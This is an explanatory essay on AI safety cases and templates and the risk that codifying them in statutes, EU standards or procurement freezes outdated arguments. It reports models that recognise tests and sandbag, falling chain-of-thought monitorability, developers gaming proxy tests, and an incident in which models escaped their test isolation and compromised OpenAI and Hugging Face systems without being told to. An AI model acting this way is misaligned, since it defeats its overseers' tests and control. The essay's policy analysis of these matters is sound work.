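# Ossification of AI safety-case templates in law, standards and procurement

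## Safety cases, templates and what it means to codify them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in the nuclear, aviation and offshore industries have written safety cases for decades. Since about 2024, AI developers, academics and government institutes have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Part of that work is developing templates, which are reusable argument structures with slots that a developer fills in for a particular model.

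A safety-case template is optional until someone with authority makes it compulsory. Codifying a template means putting all or part of it into a law, a standard, a regulator's official guidance or a government purchase contract. The worry is that a codified template will ossify, meaning that it will stay in force after the facts it relied on have changed. No known law yet prescribes a safety-case template for frontier AI, so this is a forecast about rules that lawmakers, standards bodies and public buyers might write.

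### A safety case for a garden swing

Suppose a parent hangs a swing from an oak tree and a neighbour asks whether it is safe. "Yes" is a vague claim. A better one is that the swing is safe for one child of up to 40 kilograms, on this branch, this summer. The parent's evidence is a note that the rope and branch held 120 kilograms of sandbags for an hour, and tape measurements showing that the seat is half a metre above the ground and well clear of the trunk.

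That still leaves out why the evidence supports the claim. The parent might explain that a child on a swing gets hurt if something breaks or if the child hits something, and that the sandbags address the first risk and the tape measure the second. This explanation is the argument, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe as the bridge between what people know or assume and the claim. A folder of test reports lacks this argument, so Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practice amounts to a safety case. The developer has to argue for an outcome, starting from the presumption that the system is unsafe.

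The argument is also the weakest part of the swing's safety case, because a child can fall off and neither the sandbags nor the tape measure has any bearing on that risk.

Safety engineers draw their arguments as diagrams partly to make holes like this one visible. Goal structuring notation (GSN), which dates from a University of York project in the early 1990s, has six core elements. For the swing, a rectangle at the top holds the main claim, called a goal. A context symbol beside it records the setting (one child at a time, this oak, this summer). A parallelogram below the goal gives the strategy, "argue over each way a child could get hurt". The strategy leads to two smaller goals, "the rope and branch will hold" and "the child will hit nothing". Each of these leads to a circle, called a solution, that points to a piece of evidence. An oval marked A, attached to the strategy, states the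 assumption that a child can be hurt only by a break or a collision. Another oval, marked J, could hold a justification, such as why three times the child's weight is a sensible test load. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by", and arrows with hollow heads mean "in the context of".

The swing diagram follows all the rules of GSN even though the assumption in its oval is false. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) makes clear that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true.

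Claims, arguments, evidence (CAE) is the main alternative. In CAE, the same swing example has a top claim, then an argument node, then two sub-claims, with evidence at the bottom. The argument node uses one of a small set of standard moves called blocks. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as the parent did with breaking and hitting. Concretion gives a vague word a definite meaning, so "safe" might become "no injury worse than a bruise". Substitution uses one thing in place of another, here sandbags for a child, and this requires a reason to think the two are alike in the way that matters. The statement that there are no other ways to get hurt becomes a side-claim attached to the argument node.

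For most purposes the choice between GSN and CAE matters little, but CAE users have a habit of leaving side-claims out of outlines. Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) that they often do this for conciseness, although a real application would have to state the side-claims and justify them. This matters because other people copy the outline, and many of the assumptions are in the side-claims.

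### Sketch, template and completed case

People use "safety case" loosely for documents at different stages. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, distinguishes these stages. Its early 2025 post *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a sketch as a best guess at how to write the argument for a particular system, and a template as a rough argument that someone can fill in for a particular system. A parent who writes the argument that a rope hung from an oak will be safe, guessing at the test results before buying any rope, has a sketch. A village leaflet that reads "the [rope] holds [number] times the weight of [heaviest user]" is a template. A completed safety case has no guesses or blanks, and the evidence it cites exists.

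A sketch is more detailed than a template but harder to apply to other systems, as the AI Security Institute acknowledges in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024). The institute wants both sketches and templates.

*Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, 2021) gives a worked example of a template. Its top line reads, in effect, "software Y is acceptably safe to operate within system Z". A table supplies the values: fuel control software, an engine system, and two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion. Filling in the table generates the whole argument, down to separate goals for how the software manages fuel distribution, the pump and the cut-off valve. One line, the assumption that all system hazards have been correctly identified, has no slot to fill, so it appears word for word in every case built from the template, whether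 or not anyone has checked it.

The working group uses "template" narrowly, for argument fragments that repeat many times, and calls broader reusable structures "patterns". Lee and colleagues use the two words in nearly the opposite way. The working group also wants every pattern to have a written definition that includes when the pattern applies and what it assumes. A lawmaker who copied only the diagram would omit the information readers need to know when to stop using the pattern.

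The working group suggests that a pattern can begin as an abstraction of an argument that has already succeeded. In AI, the template came first. Goemans and colleagues, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), published a template for arguing that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm through cyberattacks, and showed where it would fit into a larger case that nobody had written. The AI Security Institute presented it as a proof of concept covering some of the relevant arguments. Some months later, the institute's researchers said they still could not write full and correct safety cases for frontier AI. The template was therefore not based on a finished example, which is a reason to expect early versions to need many changes.

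### Goal-based and prescriptive rules

The standard example of the difference between goal-based and prescriptive rules is a cliff. It comes from *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (2001), by Penny, Eaton and colleagues at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard. A goal-based rule requires the landowner to prevent people from falling over the edge, while a prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high, which anyone with a tape measure can check. Under the goal-based rule, the landowner may move the path or plant a thick hedge instead, but must then persuade the regulator that the alternative works.

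People usually class safety cases with goal-based rules because of that duty to persuade. When a rule leaves the method open, the regulator has no list of required steps to check, so the developer has to supply a justification, which is the safety case. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the country's approach to health and safety law as primarily goal-setting, on the principle that those who create risks are best placed to control them.

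Penny and colleagues criticised prescriptive rules for several reasons. A company that carries out the mandated steps has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the blame falls on the rules and their makers. Prescriptive rules are also based on past experience, which makes them a poor fit for an innovative industry. And because they record the best practice of the time they were written, they go out of date as technology changes and may prevent companies from adopting current best practice. AI researchers who favour safety cases rely heavily on this last point. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, for example, call safety cases a "future-proof tool" because developers can choose the methods that suit each system.

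The argument is sensible, but nobody has really tested it. In *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, Rae and McDermid (2012) asked whether empirical evidence favoured one kind of rule over the other and reached no definitive conclusion.

### How a flexible method becomes a fixed rule

Now suppose the regulator drops the metre-high rail and instead requires every landowner to argue for safety under the same four headings, in the same order, with the same kinds of evidence. Landowners can still choose their safety measures, but they can no longer choose how to justify them. People adopted this method to get away from fixed rules, but it has become a fixed rule that limits the choice of measures in practice, since a measure whose benefit fits under none of the headings earns no credit.

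This is roughly what happened, in a mild form, in Penny and colleagues' own example. SW01 was a draft Civil Aviation Authority requirement for the software in ground-based air traffic systems, and its drafters conceived it as goal-based. It nonetheless set the top claim, that the software's risks are acceptable, and four claims beneath it:

- that all the evidence comes from a known version of the software;
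- that the safety requirements are the right ones;
- that the software meets them;
- that engineers can trace each requirement through to the implementation, and that nothing else in the software undermines safety.

SW01 also supplied the argument joining these four to the top, and limited the arguments and evidence the company could offer below them. The drafters had good reason to do this, because companies could cite any of several international standards and the regulator needed a comparable level of assurance whichever one they picked. Penny and colleagues also expected the requirements to influence the structure of new safety cases, because compliant ones would be "easier to licence".

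Researchers already disagree openly about codifying AI safety-case templates. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, think it could help to standardise argument templates that are useful to several developers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to an earlier suggestion by Clymer and colleagues of "concretising" safety arguments into hard standards. They write that safety cases are "not templates which are thereafter hardened into rules". That seems right about the purpose of safety cases, but it is too strong as a description of how regulators behave, because SW01 turned the upper part of the argument into rules while remaining goal-based in most other respects.

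### What counts as ossification

A codified template has ossified when it stays in force after its assumptions have failed or a better template exists. Suppose the town council turns the parent's method into a permit condition that requires a sandbag test for strength and a tape measurement of the clearance under the empty seat. This works for rope. Then families start hanging swings on elastic cord. The cord holds the sandbags and the empty seat still hangs half a metre up, but a bouncing child hits the ground. The council's form was based on the assumption that swings do not stretch, and it had no place to record that one does. If the council keeps the condition in force, the template has ossified.

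The definition also covers a less alarming case. Someone could invent a cheap strain sensor that gives better warning than sandbags, and the council could keep refusing its readings. Families would miss out on an improvement, but they wouldn't be falsely reassured, because the old test would still be valid.

When an individual safety case goes out of date, the developer can repeat the tests and rewrite it without any change to the law. An illustrative AI safety case by Buhl, Sett and colleagues plans for this. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and from the software around the model, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds those allowances, the developer must prepare a new case. A developer cannot fix an ossified template in the same way, because someone else controls the text, and a sounder argument in a different form would not comply.

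The term also excludes a template that was poor from the start. The swing argument already ignored the risk of falling off when the parent wrote it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar criticism of the cyberattack template, in which a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If they are right, codifying that template would be a mistake even if nothing changed afterwards. Better review before adoption would catch such a flaw, but it would not catch the problem of the elastic cord, which did not exist when the council did its review.

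### How much a rule can fix

The table below lists degrees of codification, from the least a rule can fix to the most. Its AI examples are invented.

| What the rule fixes | For the swing | For an AI model | What must stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | No child comes to serious harm | The model poses no unacceptable risk | The harm still matters |
| The topics | The case covers breaking, hitting and falling | The case covers cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control | The list includes the important dangers |
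| The argument structure | One sub-claim per hazard, joined in a set way | The developer argues that the model lacks dangerous abilities | That reasoning is sound for the models in question |
| The accepted evidence | Sandbags, and a tape measure on the empty seat | Results on harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones | The tests still track the danger |
| The pass mark | Three times the child's weight; half a metre | A score below a set figure on a named test | The figure still separates safe from unsafe |

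Each row usually depends on the ones above it. A pass mark needs a test, and a test is only worth running if it supports some claim in the argument. So a rule that fixes the pass mark tends to rely on every assumption in the right-hand column, and each added assumption can only lower the chance that all of them still hold in five years. The lower rows also change faster. People's view of what counts as a catastrophe shifts slowly, while a test can stop being informative within one generation of models. In the swing example, the elastic cord invalidated the last two rows but not the first three.

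The scale also shows who can correct problems. When a rule specifies only the goal, a developer who notices that an argument has stopped working can replace it the next day. Each further row adds a repair that only the rule-maker can make.

The top row is not necessarily the best place for a rule to stop. Penny and colleagues report that some defence contractors working under goal-based standards found it hard to formulate reasonable arguments or provide convincing evidence, and a regulator can do little with a bad argument except send it back. The order of the rows is also approximate. A rule can require a named test while leaving the argument open, and a pass mark in an annex that a regulator can amend quickly may cause less trouble than a list of topics in a statute. A number does not always belong in the bottom row either. Buhl, Sett and colleagues' illustrative case defines unacceptable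 risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That figure is part of the goal because it does not commit anyone to a particular test.

SW01 codified only part of the safety case, fixing the upper claims and setting limits on the evidence. Its drafters also wanted a set procedure for deciding, on a scale from one to five, how rigorous the evidence for each requirement had to be. They prototyped scoring methods and decision graphs but found nothing suitable for a regulation, so they left the company to propose each level and the regulator to accept it.

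## What the AI templates contain and which parts date fastest

In the garden example, elastic cord made the sandbag test useless but didn't change the goal of keeping children unhurt. Parts of the AI templates that researchers have published since 2024 also become outdated at different speeds, and some are already out of date for the models of 2026.

### Four reasons a model might be safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four categories. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute's work builds directly on that paper.

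They explain the categories with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), if the robber is in jail (control), if the robber is strongly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or if the manager of a good security service vouches for its safety (deference).

In an inability argument, the developer claims that an AI model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every safeguard removed. In a control argument, the developer accepts that an unrestrained model might cause one but claims that measures such as monitoring and isolation prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do great harm but claims that it consistently behaves as intended. A deference argument is for systems so complex that people can no longer judge the evidence themselves and instead rely on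 AI advisers that have already earned their trust. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these four arguments in order as models grew more capable.

They also rated sixteen specific arguments as weak, moderate or strong on three scales. An argument is strong on practicality if a frontier company could do the remaining work within a year. It is strong on maximum strength if it could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on its own. Scalability measures how capable a model can become before the argument stops working. A moderate scalability rating means the argument still works for a system that automates at least half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. A strong rating means it still works for a system whose output people can no longer reliably check.

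The ratings belong to arguments, not to whole categories, so the table gives the main argument or arguments in each.

| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model fails tests of dangerous capabilities | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control: points common to all control arguments | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
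| Trustworthiness: the model is not behaving well merely until it gets a chance to misbehave | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Trustworthiness: the model's internal workings show that it believes its actions are harmless | Moderate | Varies | Strong |
| Deference: truthful AI advisers judge the system safe | Moderate | Varies | Strong |

These are judgements that four researchers made in early 2024 without measuring anything. A lawmaker at the time who wanted an argument that developers could actually produce would have been drawn to inability, the first row, which is among the easiest arguments to make and can be very convincing. But Clymer and colleagues expected it to expire first, because a model able to do half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the abilities the tests look for, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running.

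### The cyber inability template, step by step

Goemans and colleagues' *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024) is an inability argument about cyberattacks. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood kind of argument, and because developers were already relying on it, often without stating it. The template goes from a broad claim to a test score in four steps, each of which needs an assumption.

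The top claim is that the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The first step breaks this claim into risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. A developer needs to test only the easiest risk models, those that call for the least sophisticated abilities. This assumes that an AI model too weak to help with easy attacks will not help with hard ones either. The assumption usually holds for people but is less safe for AI models, which can be good at something difficult and bad at something that looks simpler.

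Letting a model try to attack a real power grid would be dangerous, so the second step uses proxy tasks instead. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system, with separate sets for finding weaknesses and exploiting them. The pass mark is based on human performance, and the model must not raise the non-expert's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. This step assumes that a model which fails the exercises would also fail at a real attack, and that scores on the exercises match real differences in skill. Goemans and colleagues admit that volunteers in a study may not share the motives or constraints of real attackers, and that a company in a hurry has reason to choose tasks its model does badly on.

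Although failing the exercises is evidence that a model is harmless, a model that passes them isn't necessarily dangerous. Once models start to pass, a developer can test them on harder, more realistic tasks and may be able to rebuild the argument.

In the third step, the developer decides how to run the tests. The AI can work alone, with hints from an evaluator, or in conversation with a human volunteer. Each setting represents a different kind of misuse, since a skilled attacker might build an automated agent on top of the model instead of chatting with it. The developer has to assume that the chosen settings cover what attackers will do.

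The last step, the score itself, depends on the assumption that a low score reflects low ability. This can be wrong if evaluators haven't tried hard enough to get the model's best work through better prompts, extra software tools or fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep trying until more effort yields little. The assumption can also be wrong if the model is sandbagging, meaning that it underperforms on purpose. Goemans and colleagues considered it "very unlikely" that the frontier models of 2024 could do this.

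At three points in the template, Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence that a list is complete. The assumption that every cyberattack is either conventional or novel is harmless, since it is true by definition. The other two could be false. One is that the choice of tasks and the pass marks are all that matters about the proxies, and the other is that poor effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons for a misleadingly low score.

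A separate branch deals with novel attacks that nobody can list in advance. Instead of test results, the developer offers plans to monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Harm may spread faster than monitoring detects it, and companies are reluctant to withdraw a product. But the plans do not depend on forecasting what the model will be able to do.

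### Frameworks that commit the developer to less

Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the Australian national science agency CSIRO, treat the cyber template as one instance of a more general framework. Their framework, from January 2026, lets developers combine three types of claim, five types of argument and seven families of evidence, which range from test results and expert opinion to mathematical proof and records from live use. The inability argument is one argument a developer can build from these parts, and the developer can build another when it stops being true.

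They give three reasons why older engineering practice does not carry over to AI. People discover what a model can do only after training it. There is often no correct answer to compare its output with. And an organisation that builds on somebody else's model may find that the supplier has changed it without notice. The third problem directly affects procurement, and their case study is a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. A public buyer could require an excellent safety case for a model that the supplier replaces a month later. They therefore want safety cases that draw continuously on new test results and monitoring data, with software to help developers build each version, assessors check it and oversight bodies store it.

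A framework this general should age slowly. But because it is so general, a regulator who made it compulsory would learn what type of argument the developer had chosen and little about whether the argument was good.

The University of York's BIG argument, which Habli, Hawkins and colleagues set out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), starts further from the model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument covers the whole system in the setting where people will use it, and treats safety alongside other ethical concerns. For an AI tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency, it would start with the patients, the staff and the consequences of a wrong decision, and reach the model's test scores much later. A new model would then disrupt the later part of the argument but leave most of the earlier part unchanged. This approach suits a hospital, but it is harder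 for the developer of a general-purpose model, who often doesn't know who will use the model or for what.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, concerns an earlier decision than any of these. The company wants structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The three main headings of its guidelines are technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model has acted against its developer's intentions.

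*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist Bu Shuqing, describes what comes under each heading. The technical part of the case must cover how the training discourages bad behaviour, how well the developer has isolated the environments where the model runs, and how quickly monitoring would catch a problem. Once the case is ready, a member of another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect. After a serious incident, OpenAI is to investigate the cause and publish its findings.

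IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) adds that the executives in charge of a training run should be accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and for the response to any incident. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

Much of this is procedure, so it relies on few assumptions about what models can do. For example, a chief scientist can veto the training of a model whether it is weak or very strong. But the procedures depend on people, and a dissenting report is of little use if its writer is afraid to dissent. There is some reason to worry about that. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI had just dismissed all three from its safety staff and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme,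 and Korbak had co-written the 2024 cyber template. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but a regulator who copied the dissenting report into a rule would need to consider who protects its writer.

OpenAI expects its guidelines to change and says it is working on a framework to codify them. This framework would be the company's own, not a law or a standard.

### A 2025 rule meets a 2026 model

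Suppose that in early 2025 a government had required developers to complete the cyber inability template before releasing any frontier model. This would have been defensible, because the template was the most detailed one available for a frontier model and inability was the argument companies were already using.

Suppose OpenAI had to complete the template for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported in August 2026 on preliminary evidence that this model, then still unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Critical is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The uncertainty makes little difference to this example, because under the 2025 rule the case fails if the model can raise a technical non-expert to the level of an apprentice, which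 is far below Critical.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives more direct evidence of what the company's models could do by then. It reports that, during internal cyber tests for which OpenAI had reduced its safeguards, the models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

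The table goes through the template part by part for a model of this kind.

| Part of the template | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Claim that the model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk | Fails |
| Claim that it cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level | Fails |
| List of risk models | The developer can refill it, but the AI acting by itself now belongs on the list |
| Proxy tasks, pass marks and test settings | The developer can refill them, but better tests would confirm the ability |
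| Plans for monitoring, revision and withdrawal | The developer can refill them, and they are still useful |
| Case for safety that rests on safeguards | The template has no place for it |

The second column doesn't show that Goemans and colleagues based their risk models on human attackers, from novices to well-resourced states, with the AI as their assistant. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by an AI acting alone to future research because the possibility seemed speculative in 2024. A developer could now enter "the model itself" as the attacker, but the pass mark would then make no sense, because it measures how much the AI improves a person's performance.

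In the last row, the developer could collect excellent evidence about its safeguards and have no permitted argument in which to use it. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was presenting the company's case in terms of sealed-off research environments, alignment tests, close monitoring and protections against misuse. Under the 2025 rule, the question of whether these measures are good enough would never come up, because an inability argument is by definition about what the model could do with no safeguards at all.

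A legislature that made the template compulsory in 2025 would have thought it was asking developers to justify their decisions. It would instead have banned all models above apprentice level, because of how one group of researchers laid out a diagram. If lawmakers had wanted that ban, the template would be working as intended. A model that can break into other companies' systems should perhaps stay unreleased, but the ban would also catch models far weaker than Astra, including ones that defenders could use to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI argues for getting such models to defenders quickly, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

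A developer under that kind of pressure would look for ways to pass. It could choose exercises that its model does badly on, or define the risk models so narrowly that the answer is always no. It could also define "the AI system" to include the safeguards around the model, and then truthfully claim that the system cannot carry out an attack. That claim is a control argument, and it may be sound. But the regulator would be judging it on a form designed for a different kind of argument, with no space to address whether anyone can remove or get around the safeguards, which is the most important question.

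The rule would also come too late. Goemans and colleagues designed their template for the decision to release a model, but the Hugging Face incident happened inside OpenAI during testing, before a safety case would have been due. OpenAI has since been rewriting its safety rulebook because it had become outdated, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026).

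### Models that recognise tests

Astra would at least fail the 2025 template openly. A model that can tell when it is in a test might pass it.

OpenAI's September guidelines call for teams to track whether a model in training recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour accordingly, as 卜 reports. This suggests that the company no longer considers the possibility far-fetched, but it doesn't show how often models do this or how their behaviour changes. A model that notices a test might behave better, making tests of its trustworthiness unreliable, or perform worse (sandbagging), making tests of its capabilities unreliable. Only sandbagging directly undermines an inability argument. Even so, "very unlikely" was a judgement about the models of 2024, and a template that still relied on it in 2026 would need new evidence for that claim.

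Goemans and colleagues relied mainly on fine-tuning for reassurance that a model isn't hiding an ability, since training it on examples of the task ought to bring the ability out. They noted that this can fail when the examples show a method that doesn't suit the model. Clymer and colleagues added that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training, and that researchers did not yet understand the method's assumptions very well. A developer can still provide evidence for this part of the template, but the regulator should give it less weight than it might have had in 2024.

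The problem also affects arguments that a model is trustworthy, which a developer may turn to when it can no longer claim that the model is unable to cause harm. The evidence for trustworthiness is good behaviour under testing, and that evidence is much weaker if the model behaves well because it has noticed the test.

One way around this is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs that it is planning something it shouldn't. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues ranked arguments from written-out reasoning among the three highest overall. But Korbak and colleagues mention a drop in how well people can monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models, which Korbak had been trying to explain before the dismissal. The method has not collapsed and may recover. Still, a legislature that was wary of inability arguments in 2025 and required developers to rely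 on readable reasoning instead would be having second thoughts too.

### From the most durable component to the least

The evidence covers only two years and comes mostly from one company and one kind of danger, so the following order of components is tentative. It runs roughly from those that last longest to those that date fastest.

1. The goal. "No unacceptable cyber risk" is as good an aim in 2026 as it was in 2024. The division into conventional and novel attacks cannot go out of date either, because every attack is one or the other. Neither gives a regulator much to check.

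2. Duties to challenge, stop and revise. Dissenting reports, vetoes and emergency plans work for models of any ability, provided that people are free to use them.

3. The grammar of the argument. Lee and colleagues' types of claim and evidence should survive most changes in technology, since they leave the developer to decide what to argue.

4. The list of dangers. Goemans and colleagues' examples were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and all three still belong on it. Such a list is more likely to need additions than deletions.

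5. The decision that the case covers. A template for releases looked sufficient in 2024. By September 2026 OpenAI wanted a case before it continued training.

6. The risk models. The human attackers of 2024 are still a threat, but the list had no place for an AI that attacks on its own.

7. The kind of argument. Inability doesn't wear out gradually. It works until a model gains the dangerous ability, and then it stops working for that model altogether. It may remain perfectly good for smaller models, so a rule that permits it will last much longer than a rule that demands it.

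8. The methods for getting a model's best performance. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues described fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the gold standard. A rule that required evaluators to use the best available method would have aged better than one that named this method.

9. The proxy tasks and pass marks. One of Clymer and colleagues' examples of a task that might give warning of an AI acquiring destructive power was to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online jobs. A model that can break out of its test environment and into another company's systems could presumably manage the sign-up form.

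## How a template becomes binding

An AI safety-case template has no legal force when it is first published. A legislature could make it binding by copying it into law, and a regulator could do nearly as much by announcing that a completed template will normally be enough to show compliance. A standards body could adopt a test from the template, and the law could then presume that any system passing it is safe. A government agency could refuse to buy a system that comes without a completed template. Even if none of these bodies acts, a court might ask a developer why it ignored the template after its system harmed someone.

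An AI safety-case template could become binding through statute, a regulator's guidance, technical standards, procurement or the courts. These routes differ in who writes the text, who can change it, and what happens to a developer that doesn't follow it.

### Statute

Only the legislature can amend a statute, unless it has given an official some of that power. A developer that departs from the statute's text breaks the law.

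California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework describes how a company handles risk across all its models, so it is not a safety case, and SB 53 never mentions safety cases. The law lists topics the framework must cover, such as the thresholds for recognising a dangerous capability, but lets each company set its own thresholds.

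The legislature therefore decides the topics, and the company decides what to write under them. A company that finds a better test can amend its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Until then, the old version binds it, and TensorFeed's *Great American AI Act preemption* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation, enforced by the state's attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which requires a safety case.

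Legislators usually build on existing material. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026. It reports that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. If several companies voluntarily adopted the same safety-case template, it would become the kind of industry practice that successful bills have mirrored. This pattern may not last, because the bills that reached Congress late in 2026 go well beyond what companies already do.

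Companies also write drafts themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reported on a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and argued that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. OpenAI prefers to start with the states. Its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), calls this "reverse federalism" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Under this approach, states converge on common safeguards, which become a national baseline that Congress can codify. Lehane adds that harmonising requirements does not mean freezing them. The two seem hard to separate, though, because a state that improves its wording no longer matches the others, and matching them was the reason for copying the wording.

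### A regulator's guidance

A regulator writes its own guidance and can usually revise it without going back to the legislature. Guidance is not optional in practice, even though ignoring it is not an offence in itself.

British health and safety law has a particularly strong form of it, the approved code of practice. HSE writes these codes and needs a minister's consent to issue or change them. If HSE prosecutes a company that did not follow a relevant part of a code, the court must treat the breach as proved unless the company shows that it complied in some other way. A company may use another method, but it must be ready to defend that method in a criminal trial.

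No regulator has yet made an AI safety-case template binding in this way. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes templates, but it cannot penalise a developer for using a different argument.

California is further along, although its law, SB 53, covers frameworks rather than safety cases. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to avoid both entrenching ineffective policies by acting too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. It lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose enough for officials to check it. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be, and Ziosi and colleagues expect early choices of this kind to shape how the state manages risk for years. Even if a statute specifies only the topics a framework must cover, a particular argument structure can become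 mandatory in practice if officials start returning frameworks that lack it.

### Standards that give a presumption of compliance

The EU AI Act imposes general duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which come about in three steps:

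1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard.
2. Technical committees, with many members from industry, draft and approve it.
3. The Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties the standard covers. A company may legally use another method, but it must show the Commission that its method is adequate. If it breaches the duties themselves, it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

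A developer with a model ready to launch has a reason to follow the standard, because doing so takes some paperwork, while departing from it means an open-ended argument with a regulator. An alternative safety argument would have to be much better to justify the delay.

The standards for these models are still at the planning stage. In the meantime, companies can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025 after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The Code requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework and to write a report on each covered model. In the report, the company must justify its conclusion that the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no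 longer hold.

This is the closest thing to a required safety case in current frontier AI regulation. It includes a claim, reasons, evidence and an account of when the argument might stop holding. The Code does not dictate the structure of the argument, so a developer can base it on inability one year and switch to control the next.

A harmonised standard could take that freedom away. The law already imposes the duty and provides for a standard to be written, so a committee could add a template without any legislature voting on it. Of the five routes, this seems the most likely to turn a template into a rule while everyone involved thinks of it as a technical matter.

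### Procurement conditions

A buyer can set conditions that no law requires and change them for the next contract. A supplier that won't meet them loses the sale. If a supplier agrees to the conditions and then doesn't meet them, it is in breach of contract, and the buyer may refuse the goods.

The UK Ministry of Defence has bought systems this way for decades. Its Defence Standard 00-56 requires a contractor to produce a safety case, which it defines much as AI researchers now do. The standard is not a law and takes effect when a contract cites it. It does not prescribe the same argument for every ship, aircraft and radio, so a government can require safety cases without requiring a template.

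A contract normally names a particular issue of a standard, so a supplier may still be working to that issue long after the ministry has published a better one. The two sides can agree to update the contract, but the supplier will want to settle who pays for the change.

The current proposal for frontier AI is OpenAI's blueprint for US federal regulation, published in 2026. It includes a procurement gate that depends on assessments by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a gate binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The agency would need enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

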